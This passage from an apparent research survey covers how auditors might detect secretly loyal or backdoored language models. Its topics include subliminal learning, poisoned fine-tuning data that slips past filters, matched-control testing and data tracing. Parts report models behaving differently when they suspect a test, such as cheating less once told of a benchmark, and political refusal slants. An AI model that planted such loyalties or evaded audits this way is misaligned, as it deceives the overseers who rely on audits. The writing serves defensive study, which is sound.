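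The researchers had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with various tools and submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. When the agent had only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time, averaged over all 14 behaviours. When it also had summaries of Petri's conversations, it succeeded only 30.9% of the time. Most of Petri's standard scenarios give the model an opportunity for dramatic sabotage, so they are poorly suited to exposing a slight preference in a policy memo. The agent also tended to follow up on whatever Petri had found, and asked roughly a third as many questions of its own.

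The best tools in that study were versions of techniques that had mostly failed for Lamerton and Roger. One had the tested model continue pieces of text, another had it write the user's messages, and a third supplied the start of its answers. Unlike Lamerton and Roger's versions, these used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 52% to 58% of its investigations.

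In one success, the agent detected a behaviour resembling a loyalty, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the model wrote the users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included many such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

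In principle, the same technique could make a loyal model imitate the extremist users it had learned from. Lamerton and Roger tried it with 30 answers per model at each level and found nothing until they named the politician. More varied prompts might have worked better. They also required an answer to state the whole loyalty correctly, whereas Sheshadri's agent could follow up on a hint and had ten guesses. Their zero detection rates may therefore partly reflect a modest effort and a strict standard. But the helper model's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest versions in Sheshadri's collection, which had learned from example conversations and were then trained more heavily not to confess. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on those versions.

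The Russian loyalty may also be a weaker test than it seems. Before using the smaller Qwen versions of these models, Kane and colleagues checked whether each one showed its documented behaviour. They decided in advance that, to pass, a model had to show it on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. Only 7 of the 13 models they checked passed, and the secretly loyal one failed. An auditor might therefore have found nothing in that model because the loyalty barely existed. Sheshadri's main results, however, come from larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

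Kane and colleagues used the seven remaining models to test a different kind of audit. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of a behaviour related to the hidden one, but let the training change only a small part of the adjustable weights. A model that already had the hidden tendency learned the blatant version faster than a model without it. This worked on all seven, including the one that flattered Anthropic's researchers, and the auditor didn't need to know what triggered the behaviour. To look for a loyalty this way, an auditor would still have to guess whom the model served and prepare examples of open favouritism. The method has not yet been tested in a realistic audit or on a model with a confirmed secret loyalty.

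### Further tests of loyal models

Lamerton (as Alamerton) has released *sl-organism-a-7b*, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, as a detection challenge for other researchers. Participants must work out whether the model has a secret loyalty and, if so, what activates it. The description deliberately gives no further details, so it is unclear whether this is one of the models from the original experiments.

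One participant in a related hackathon in July 2026 found that the model denied having any loyalty when asked directly. But in business scenarios that differed only in the company involved, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for another. This may reflect a loyalty or an ordinary quirk of a small model, like the untrained model's willingness to help extremists. Distinguishing between them would require the puzzle's answer or results from the same scenarios on the unmodified Qwen.

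2vane, in *LoyalLens*, tested Lamerton and Roger's suggestion that examining a model's internals might work where questioning it fails. 2vane trained new models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen family, some loyal to a fictional principal and some not, on data that differed by only about 120 tokens. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity told the two kinds apart perfectly, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. 2vane compares this result with Lamerton and Roger's zeros to contrast two kinds of access, but the two studies used different models and loyalties. The classifier also needed a control model with almost identical training, which an auditor of a commercial system is unlikely to have, and training it on one principal didn't help it detect loyalty to another.

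Lamerton and Kwon now plan to build models with broader loyalties, according to *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a description of their research group by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They also want to find out how an attacker could install a loyalty without human overseers noticing. They intend to test dataset monitors and black-box and white-box audits on the results.

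## Can a loyalty be carried by data that look harmless?

Lamerton and Roger's monitor caught poisoned examples because they showed an assistant helping with political violence. Such a monitor would not catch examples that are only lists of numbers. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the data acquires it. Other research has found that training on examples that are each harmless can give a model a disposition that none of them shows. Researchers have mostly demonstrated both effects with simple traits, so it is unclear whether either could implant a loyalty.

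### Owls in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers alone. According to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Training on numbers in general therefore doesn't explain the result.

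The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, which suggests that the numbers contain no message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* as showing that one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Madl (2026) adds in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the one exception is a step at right angles to that direction.

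The reason is simplest when the student learns to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J record how sensitive the outputs for a given input are to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and training tries to close that gap. The student's first step, d, is roughly proportional to the average of JᵀJΔ over the inputs, so its overlap with the teacher's change is:

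Δ · d ≈ average of |JΔ|²

An average of squares can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem doesn't determine how large the effect will be after many steps.

It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the GPT-4.1 teacher had only been instructed to love owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addressed this case in experiments on two small open models. It found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

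They also tested 16 animals by adding each one's shift directly to an untrained model. For four of them, the shift never made the model choose that animal, and the preference didn't pass to a student either. A trait that a single constant shift can't produce apparently doesn't transfer this way.

### How robust is the effect?

Subliminal learning may depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models when they used LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT-4.1 results don't show whether subliminal learning requires LoRA.

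Nief and colleagues also found that the preference usually vanished when the student's system prompt changed. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under that same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default one. A preference this fragile would be a poor basis for a loyalty, although an attacker who knew a product's system prompt might not need the loyalty to work under any other.

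The hidden signal is also weak. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), transfer grows with the number of different examples, and repeating a small set is much less effective. The open-model experiments typically used 10,000 examples, all from the biased teacher. An insider hiding 250 conversations among 60,000 is in a much worse position. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents doesn't show that 250 would be enough here, because each of those documents openly contained the trigger and the gibberish.

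Madl's results are less reassuring. He trained a student model on the outputs of a teacher that favoured a certain company, but removed the company's name from everything the student was trained to predict. The student's probability of giving that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Madl traces this to other tokens that the model represents similarly to the name, whose probabilities rise along with it. The transfer did not require the teacher and student to share a starting point. It is mainly a concern when a developer trains one model to match another's probabilities, which convey more than the finished text does.

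### Innocent examples that add up

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a different effect, which depends on the content of the examples even though no single example reveals it. They fine-tuned a model on facts about Hitler, and it took on a Hitler persona, according to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). A fact such as a person's favourite composer is harmless and fits many people, but a long list of such facts may fit only one. A model pretrained on text about him has already learned the rest of his character. The models that adopted a 19th-century voice after learning old bird names filled in the rest in a similar way.

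*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* discusses one explanation, the persona selection model. On this view, training moves the model toward the sort of assistant that would be consistent with all of the data, and the model adopts that assistant's other traits too. A set of ordinary answers that all fit a spokesman for one government could therefore instill loyalty to that government, even if none of them praised it.

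Filters told what to look for caught all of the examples about Hitler's biography, which is a recognisable theme. But they flagged under 6% of the samples in a wholly poisoned dataset that Draganov and colleagues made, and the preference still transferred.

A model can also show a general disposition that nobody planted. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on coding problems alone, and its answers to political questions began to lean liberal. They suspect that earlier training had already given the model an assistant persona with that lean, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings it out. An auditor who finds a political lean therefore can't assume that somebody put it in the fine-tuning data.

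### From a favourite to a loyalty

Data that look harmless can pass on a preference for a person as easily as a preference for owls. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened to exclude any connection with Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming him as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%.

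It is unclear what a model like this has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher loves owls, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the love or only the concept of an owl. Egan and colleagues' experiments give some reason to suspect that it acquires only the concept. When they artificially amplified what a student had learned, the student mentioned the animal even when asked for its least favourite animal or the capital of France. That looks more like a tendency to repeat the word than affection for the animal, though the amplification may have distorted the trait. Similarly, a model that tended to repeat Reagan's name wouldn't necessarily do anything for his political heirs.

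There is better evidence that behaviours can transfer. Students trained on the outputs of Cloud's misaligned teacher gave harmful answers. Madl trained students on the outputs of a teacher that tended to agree with false claims, but excluded the words that signal agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Sycophancy depends on the situation, so it is closer to a loyalty than a favourite animal is, and it seems to go beyond the constant shifts that Blank and colleagues studied. But it serves whoever is talking to the model rather than a hidden principal.

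An attacker also has difficulty controlling exactly which preference a student model learns. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often picked up a colour related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own colour. An attacker who used this method to favour one politician might get a model that favours a rival from the same party.

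On this evidence, harmless-looking data could plausibly make a model favour a country or a person. To act on a loyalty, a model would also have to recognise opportunities and choose what to do about them, and none of these experiments tested for that.

### Recording who wrote each example

If nothing in the text reveals the trait, an inspector can still ask where the text came from. Madl's sycophantic student models passed four different audits in two model families, and he concludes that controlling the teacher and the training process is the best available safeguard against such behaviours.

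A useful record would include the exact version of the model that wrote each example and the instructions it received. The model's name is not enough, because the owl-loving teacher and its control were both GPT-4.1 and differed only in their instructions. The record should also show whether that model and the new one share a starting point, since subliminal transfer is strongest when they do. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include the instructions given to the models that wrote its training data, though the kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues found should be weaker there, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra from an earlier model.

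Records of who or what wrote the data would not be enough for an inspector, who would also need to know how the developer used the data in training. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model.

### Judging the dataset as a whole

A trace too faint to see in one example may be measurable in the average of thousands. Wang and colleagues wanted to predict what fine-tuning a model on a dataset would do without fine-tuning it. They ran each example in the dataset through the model, averaged the model's internal activity, and added that average to its activity while it answered questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

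| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a language model that read the examples found nothing in any of the four datasets. The new method predicted the model's preferences for the panda and the United Kingdom well. It detected the preference for Reagan but greatly underestimated it. It also predicted that the preference for New York would rise, but that preference collapsed. The method took 449 seconds of computing for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

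These results make the method look more effective than it would be for an auditor, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, but an auditor who doesn't already know the bias would find it harder to tell which strength works best. Second, every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source. They acknowledge that a mixture of biased and normal examples would be harder. If only 250 of 60,000 conversations were poisoned, they would barely change the average.

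Madl tried to predict transfer by measuring how closely the student's first training step would point towards the teacher. In a small image-recognition network, the rank correlation between this score and actual transfer was about 0.95 (1 would be perfect). In language models, he found no version of the test that an auditor could rely on.

### Training a trial model

A more direct approach is to fine-tune a spare model on the dataset and see what changes. This catches any trait the auditor thinks to test for, whether or not the examples look suspicious. The auditor should use the whole dataset, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a hidden trait.

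An auditor looking for visible bad behaviour might learn something from a trial on a smaller, cheaper model than the one the developer plans to train. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examined how unsafe advice, sycophancy and similar traits spread from one subject to others when researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights. For any given pair of subjects, the relationship between what a model learned on the first and how it behaved on the second was nearly the same across model families and sizes.

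Testing the data on another model can miss subliminal traits, which usually don't pass between different models, so the trial has to begin from the developer's own starting weights. The auditor should also train and question the model under the system prompt it will have in use, because Nief's results indicate that a real preference may not show up otherwise.

The auditor must still guess what to ask, and Egan and colleagues have a method that avoids this. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the same starting model on each. The skills that the copies learn differ from task to task, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method looks for the most consistent change:

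estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in weights)

Here S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, so multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to whatever varies a lot. Egan and colleagues proved that the estimate is accurate if the trait is much more consistent than any skill. If its relative variance is a tenth of any skill's, only about 1% of the estimate (measured by squared length) points away from the trait, apart from small errors.

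They tested this on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using ten tasks that included number sequences, code, lists of colours and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Removing it from the tenth model suppressed the preference with little loss of skill. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait without suspecting it beforehand.

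This is the most promising result for an auditor with no suspect in mind, but it has limits. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher, and the auditor can tell which datasets share a teacher only from good records. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently is not much of a threat. That is reasonable for a general preference, but a secret loyalty may be meant to appear only in rare circumstances. They leave such conditional traits to future work.

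### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Once an auditor has noticed a suspicious behaviour, they can look for the training examples responsible. Some tracing methods use the calculations made during training to estimate how much each example influenced the behaviour. Others compare the model's internal activity on each example with its activity when it shows the behaviour, and others ask a language model to score each example. To test whether the suspected examples are responsible, the auditor has to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away.

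Rosser and Lee first ran this test on a dataset where they knew the answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
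| Estimated influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The cheap judge won because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. It would presumably do much worse on numbers written by an owl-lover.

They then tried to remove seven broad behaviours that OLMo 3 showed after ordinary fine-tuning, including a liberal lean and friendliness to the Chinese Communist Party. Only refusal of harmful requests clearly responded to targeted deletion of training examples. For most of the others, deleting the 10% or even 25% of examples most suspected of causing the behaviour worked no better than deleting examples at random. The model kept telling users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording.

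This failure matters less for a planted loyalty than it first appears. If Rosser and Lee are right that most of these behaviours were in the model before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data contained little to find. A loyalty an insider adds during fine-tuning is more like the financial advice, because it has a definite source. But an auditor who traces a political lean and finds no responsible examples can't tell whether the lean predates fine-tuning, comes from slight influences across the whole dataset, or was planted by examples the method missed.

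Influence estimates have had some success elsewhere. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples by their effect on a general trait such as sycophancy, rather than on one particular answer, and checks the ranking by retraining. According to a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the method can also detect examples that insert a sleeper agent's trigger, even when the backdoor isn't known in advance. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing examples according to their influence raised or lowered misalignment as predicted. However, the researchers couldn't explain why those examples were influential, and the most influential ones differed between models. An auditor who found such examples might therefore have trouble convincing anyone that they were sabotage.

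### Describing what a dataset teaches

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, can help with that explanation. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used one such tool, sparse autoencoders, to find the concepts that differ most reliably between the better and worse answers in preference data. They listed these concepts for the developer as things the model might learn. On Dolci, a widely used public dataset, this method helped them find that preference training made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

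In a controlled test, researchers rewrote answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and made new answer pairs for 5% of the preference prompts, to teach traits such as formality or overconfidence. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned all of the traits. Countermeasures aimed at the relevant concept then greatly reduced them, although filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits. The researchers knew which trait they had planted, so this part of the work tested how well they could remove a trait rather than whether they could discover one.

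If the data carried a loyalty, the list would ideally include "favours the governor" among the things that separate better answers from worse ones. That could happen if the answers themselves are slanted, even if the attacker has worded the slant politely. It is much less likely with subliminal data, because the concept may never become active while the model reads the examples.

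## Can auditors test for each likely beneficiary in turn?

An auditor who finds nothing in the training data, or can't see it, can still test the model for one suspected loyalty at a time. In matched-control testing, the auditor gives the model the same situation more than once, changing only the person, company or state named in it, and compares the model's behavior. If the model favors one of them and nothing in the situation explains why, that person, company or state may be its principal. The method requires only ordinary conversation with the model, and the model doesn't have to confess, but the auditor has to think of the right name and the right situation.

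### A procurement example

Suppose a health ministry uses a model to compare bids for a patient-records system, and an auditor suspects that the model is loyal to a supplier called Arden. The auditor writes two bids of nearly equal merit, one cheaper and one quicker to install, because a biased model can most easily sway a decision when either choice is defensible. One of the bids comes from Arden in half the conversations and from an invented company, Belmont, in the other half, while the rival bidder stays the same throughout. The auditor also varies the order of the bids, in case the model favours whichever it reads first.

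Say the model recommends Arden in 124 of 200 conversations (62%) and Belmont in 100 of 200 (50%). A standard way to judge the gap is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average, and n is the number of conversations with each name. Here z is about 2.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time, so the result is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

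That changes if Arden was one of 25 suspects. With a 5% standard, 25 independent tests of a fair model will produce at least one false alarm 72% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each suspect's result must have less than a 0.2% chance of occurring with a fair model (a z of about 3.1). Arden's result doesn't meet that standard. The same 12-point gap would meet it if it appeared in about 330 conversations with each name. The auditor could also treat Arden as a lead and test that company again with fresh conversations.

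Those conversations should come from many different tenders. Otherwise a quirk in how the model reads one badly worded tender could recur 200 times and be mistaken for strong evidence.

The participant in the July 2026 hackathon who examined Lamerton's puzzle model ran a small version of this test and found that the model held two companies to different standards. This is a reasonable lead, but an auditor would want several controls, because comparing only two companies can't show whether the model favours one or is unusually hard on the other.

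### Why loyalties might be easier to catch than accidents

Testing for each possible principal in turn is practical only if there aren't too many of them. Kwon argued in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that the list is finite, and Banerjee (2026) later counted about 25 high-priority principals among senior officials of hostile states, officials of the United States and its allies who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals. Auditors can't draw up a similar list of aims that arise by accident, because those could be almost anything.

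The numbers are rough, and an attacker could pick a principal who isn't on anyone's list, such as a front company. Still, the short list of likely beneficiaries is the most useful of Banerjee's five reasons for thinking that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, and the only one that depends on testing individual names.

Defenders with as much computing power and skill as the attacker can implant loyalties themselves, study how this changes a model, and look for the same signs in other models. The attacker also needs some method to check that the implant worked, and defenders might discover that method. Banerjee calls this a weak claim. He thinks a detection method might come with the attack, but he doesn't claim that it probably will.

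An attacker has to give instructions to a person or an AI system. Banerjee expects attackers to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work, so they would have to type instructions in more or less plain language. Defenders could then monitor what people ask the company's AI systems to do, which should be easier than monitoring the systems themselves, since those may be much cleverer than the defenders. This seems right for an employee using the company's own models, but monitoring requests helps less against an insider who writes the poisoned examples with a model on a private computer, or an executive who can decide which logs anyone reads.

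Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, because one attacker would have to compromise all the companies. A government could therefore give the same problem to models from three companies and investigate where they disagree. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, may affect every company's models at once if it happens because alignment is hard. Banerjee thinks this comparison could fail if an attacker compromised all the leading companies, or if one company pulled so far ahead that no other model could check its model's work. He thinks the second scenario is more likely than not.

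Catching a loyalty can also let a company remove its source. If investigators trace the loyalty to an employee, the company can fire that person and retrain the model with more confidence, whereas a training process that accidentally produced one scheming model may well produce another. Banerjee admits that this works less well against foreign states, which are hard to prosecute or to keep out of a network. Finding out whom a model serves also doesn't establish who made it do so, since a rival could implant a clumsy loyalty to a chief executive to frame him.

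These reasons make a decent case that defenders have advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against accidents. Banerjee cautions that these advantages don't make the problem easy, and he isn't confident that the companies are doing the monitoring his argument needs.

### Searching for the condition too

A loyal model may favour its principal only in certain circumstances, so an auditor with a short list of likely beneficiaries must also guess those circumstances. Testing for the right principal in the wrong circumstances will reveal nothing. Banerjee's example in *Secretly loyal AIs* is a model that slips subtle bugs into code when it notices it is working in a US government setting. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger swapped other politicians' names into their automated audits and found that the true principal stood out only if the auditor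 also knew the activation condition.

Suppose the auditor lists 40 plausible conditions, such as a government user, a conversation in Korean, a question about sanctions or a chance to edit training code, and holds 20 conversations for each principal under each condition. The principals can serve as one another's controls. If a fair model would side with each principal half the time, the auditor might examine more closely any principal the model favours in at least 15 of the 20 conversations under a condition.

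| Principals | Combinations with 40 conditions | Conversations | False leads expected from a fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 20,000 | About 20 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 400,000 | About 410 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 million | About 1,700 |

Twenty conversations per condition are enough to detect only strong favouritism. If the model sides with its principal 80% of the time when the condition holds, this screen will catch it about four times in five, but at 62%, the rate in the Arden example, it will do so only about one time in six. A loyalty that appears under all 40 conditions is far easier to find, even at 62%, because the auditor can pool the 800 conversations about each principal. The search is therefore weakest against narrow loyalties, which are the kind an attacker trying to avoid detection would choose.

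Money is a small part of this objection, and cheaper AI will make it smaller. At an assumed price of five cents a conversation, testing for 25 principals takes 20,000 conversations and costs $1,000, while testing for 2,000 takes 1.6 million and costs $80,000. A tenfold fall in price would bring the larger figure down to $8,000. Three researchers ran about 41,000 queries, though short ones, for a single study, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025). For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, nearly six times the number of conversations in the larger search. Reading old transcripts is cheaper than holding new conversations, but a developer could plainly afford either.

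Lower prices don't help the auditor choose the right conditions to test, however. If the loyalty requires three of the 40 conditions at once, there are 9,880 possible combinations, and testing just 25 principals takes almost 5 million conversations. The auditor can run far fewer by combining many conditions in one conversation, unless the loyalty also requires some of them to be absent. If the loyalty is triggered by a random password, a list of plausible situations won't include it.

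People also have to read the leads, and 1,700 would keep a team busy even if the conversations cost nothing. A second round of automated testing would rule out most of them, so reviewing the leads is more a nuisance than a barrier.

Worse, the attacker can run the same tests just as easily. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* proposes several checks for each candidate principal. For example, an auditor could claim to be that person and ask for something harmful, or measure how likely the model is to complete "my secret loyalty is to" with that person's name. The essay concedes that a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass such obvious checks. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep their scenarios secret and write new ones for each audit.

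### Models that recognise a test

Matched-control testing also fails if a loyal model detects the audit and treats Arden and Belmont alike until the audit ends. The auditor records a gap of zero, as with a clean model.

Frontier models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article about the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in 96% of its runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

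A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's own figures suggest that it sometimes does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an examination of the model's internal activity linked its belief that it was in a test to a choice it made. For three earlier models the share was 32% to 36%. As cheema complains, these percentages don't show how the choices changed, or by how much.

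*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Anthropic models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers a single task, and the opening line revealed the test, so Fable 5.2 didn't have to recognise it unaided.

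peralice's experiment was itself a matched comparison, and auditors could borrow it. They could run the Arden and Belmont tenders both with and without a line announcing a test. Favouritism that disappeared when the line was present would deserve more attention than favouritism that stayed constant, though an ordinary bias might also shrink when a model is on its best behaviour. Realistic scenarios help too. A ministry could take tenders from its own files and change the names, which should be harder for a model to recognise than anything an auditor invents.

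Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It also lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This limitation applies to the rating to the extent that the rating relies on the models' behaviour in tests.

### Slants in deployed systems

Users and researchers have found clear slants in commercial models, and a test that only swapped names might have missed the best-known one. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel". The question hadn't mentioned Musk, so an auditor couldn't have swapped his name for another. Willison could see the influence only because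 Grok displayed its searches.

The behaviour was also inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it produced a table of arguments for both sides despite the one-word limit. Grok's standing instructions didn't mention Musk and told it to look for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that the model searched for Musk's views because it could identify its maker, and xAI gave the same explanation a few days later. The company then added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

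Lehr and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments close to the procurement example. They asked GPT-4o to rate a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. When they told the model it was ChatGPT, it gave the proposal an average of 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Google's Gemini. When they falsely told it that it was Gemini, the preference reversed, with averages of 5.60 for GPT and 5.88 for Gemini. An auditor who ran only the first test would have found a statistically significant preference for OpenAI's technology and might have suspected someone at OpenAI of implanting it.

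The most careful comparison concerns China. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused.

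| Models developed in | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The invented places rule out the possibility that the Chinese models were reacting to place names in general. An auditor who counts only refusals can miss a slant, because this treats answers that avoid helping without openly refusing as help. When the researchers repeated the requests to the Chinese models in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were of this kind, compared with 2% in English.

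Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared nine older models, from 2023 and 2025, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused no more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were also false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

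### Why a slant doesn't prove that somebody planted it

The Chinese models in Liu's study refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. A model simply loyal to the Chinese government would presumably help its supporters, so the pattern looks more like developers avoiding trouble with a regulator that dislikes mass mobilisation of any kind. Liu and colleagues stress, however, that their design can't identify the cause.

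The regulator's demands are also public. Chinese rules published in 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent banned content. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese model released before those rules took effect refused much less often than the later ones. They also found that the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so a general difference in quality or caution is unlikely to explain it. However, they warn that this kind of comparison doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

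Sometimes the slant comes from the provider's filters rather than the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested nineteen models on harmless political claims and on claims critical of China, attributes some of the missing answers to such filters. An auditor who can run the model without the provider's software can check for this. One who can only use the public service may search the training data for the cause of a slant that the filters produced.

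Ordinary text can produce a slant too. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that extra pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state made an open model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. American models seem to have absorbed some of the same material. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A state that fills the internet with favourable articles may influence many companies' models at once, without having to break into any company. This also weakens Banerjee's suggestion that models from different companies can check one another.

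Secret loyalty is hardest to establish when the suspected principal is well known. The essay on hidden loyalties observes that a model's bias towards someone is weaker evidence of loyalty the more prominent that person is in the training data, and nearly all of Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals are prominent. Bias towards an obscure engineer at an AI company would be much harder to explain innocently.

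Signs of concealment would strengthen the case. Favouritism that appears only when the model seems to treat a conversation as unobserved, or only for users who can help the principal, is hard to attribute to newspapers or a content filter. The auditor can also run the same comparison on earlier versions of the model. If a slant appears suddenly after one round of fine-tuning, investigators know which name to look for and have far fewer examples to search.

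## Can examining a model's internal workings reveal a loyalty?

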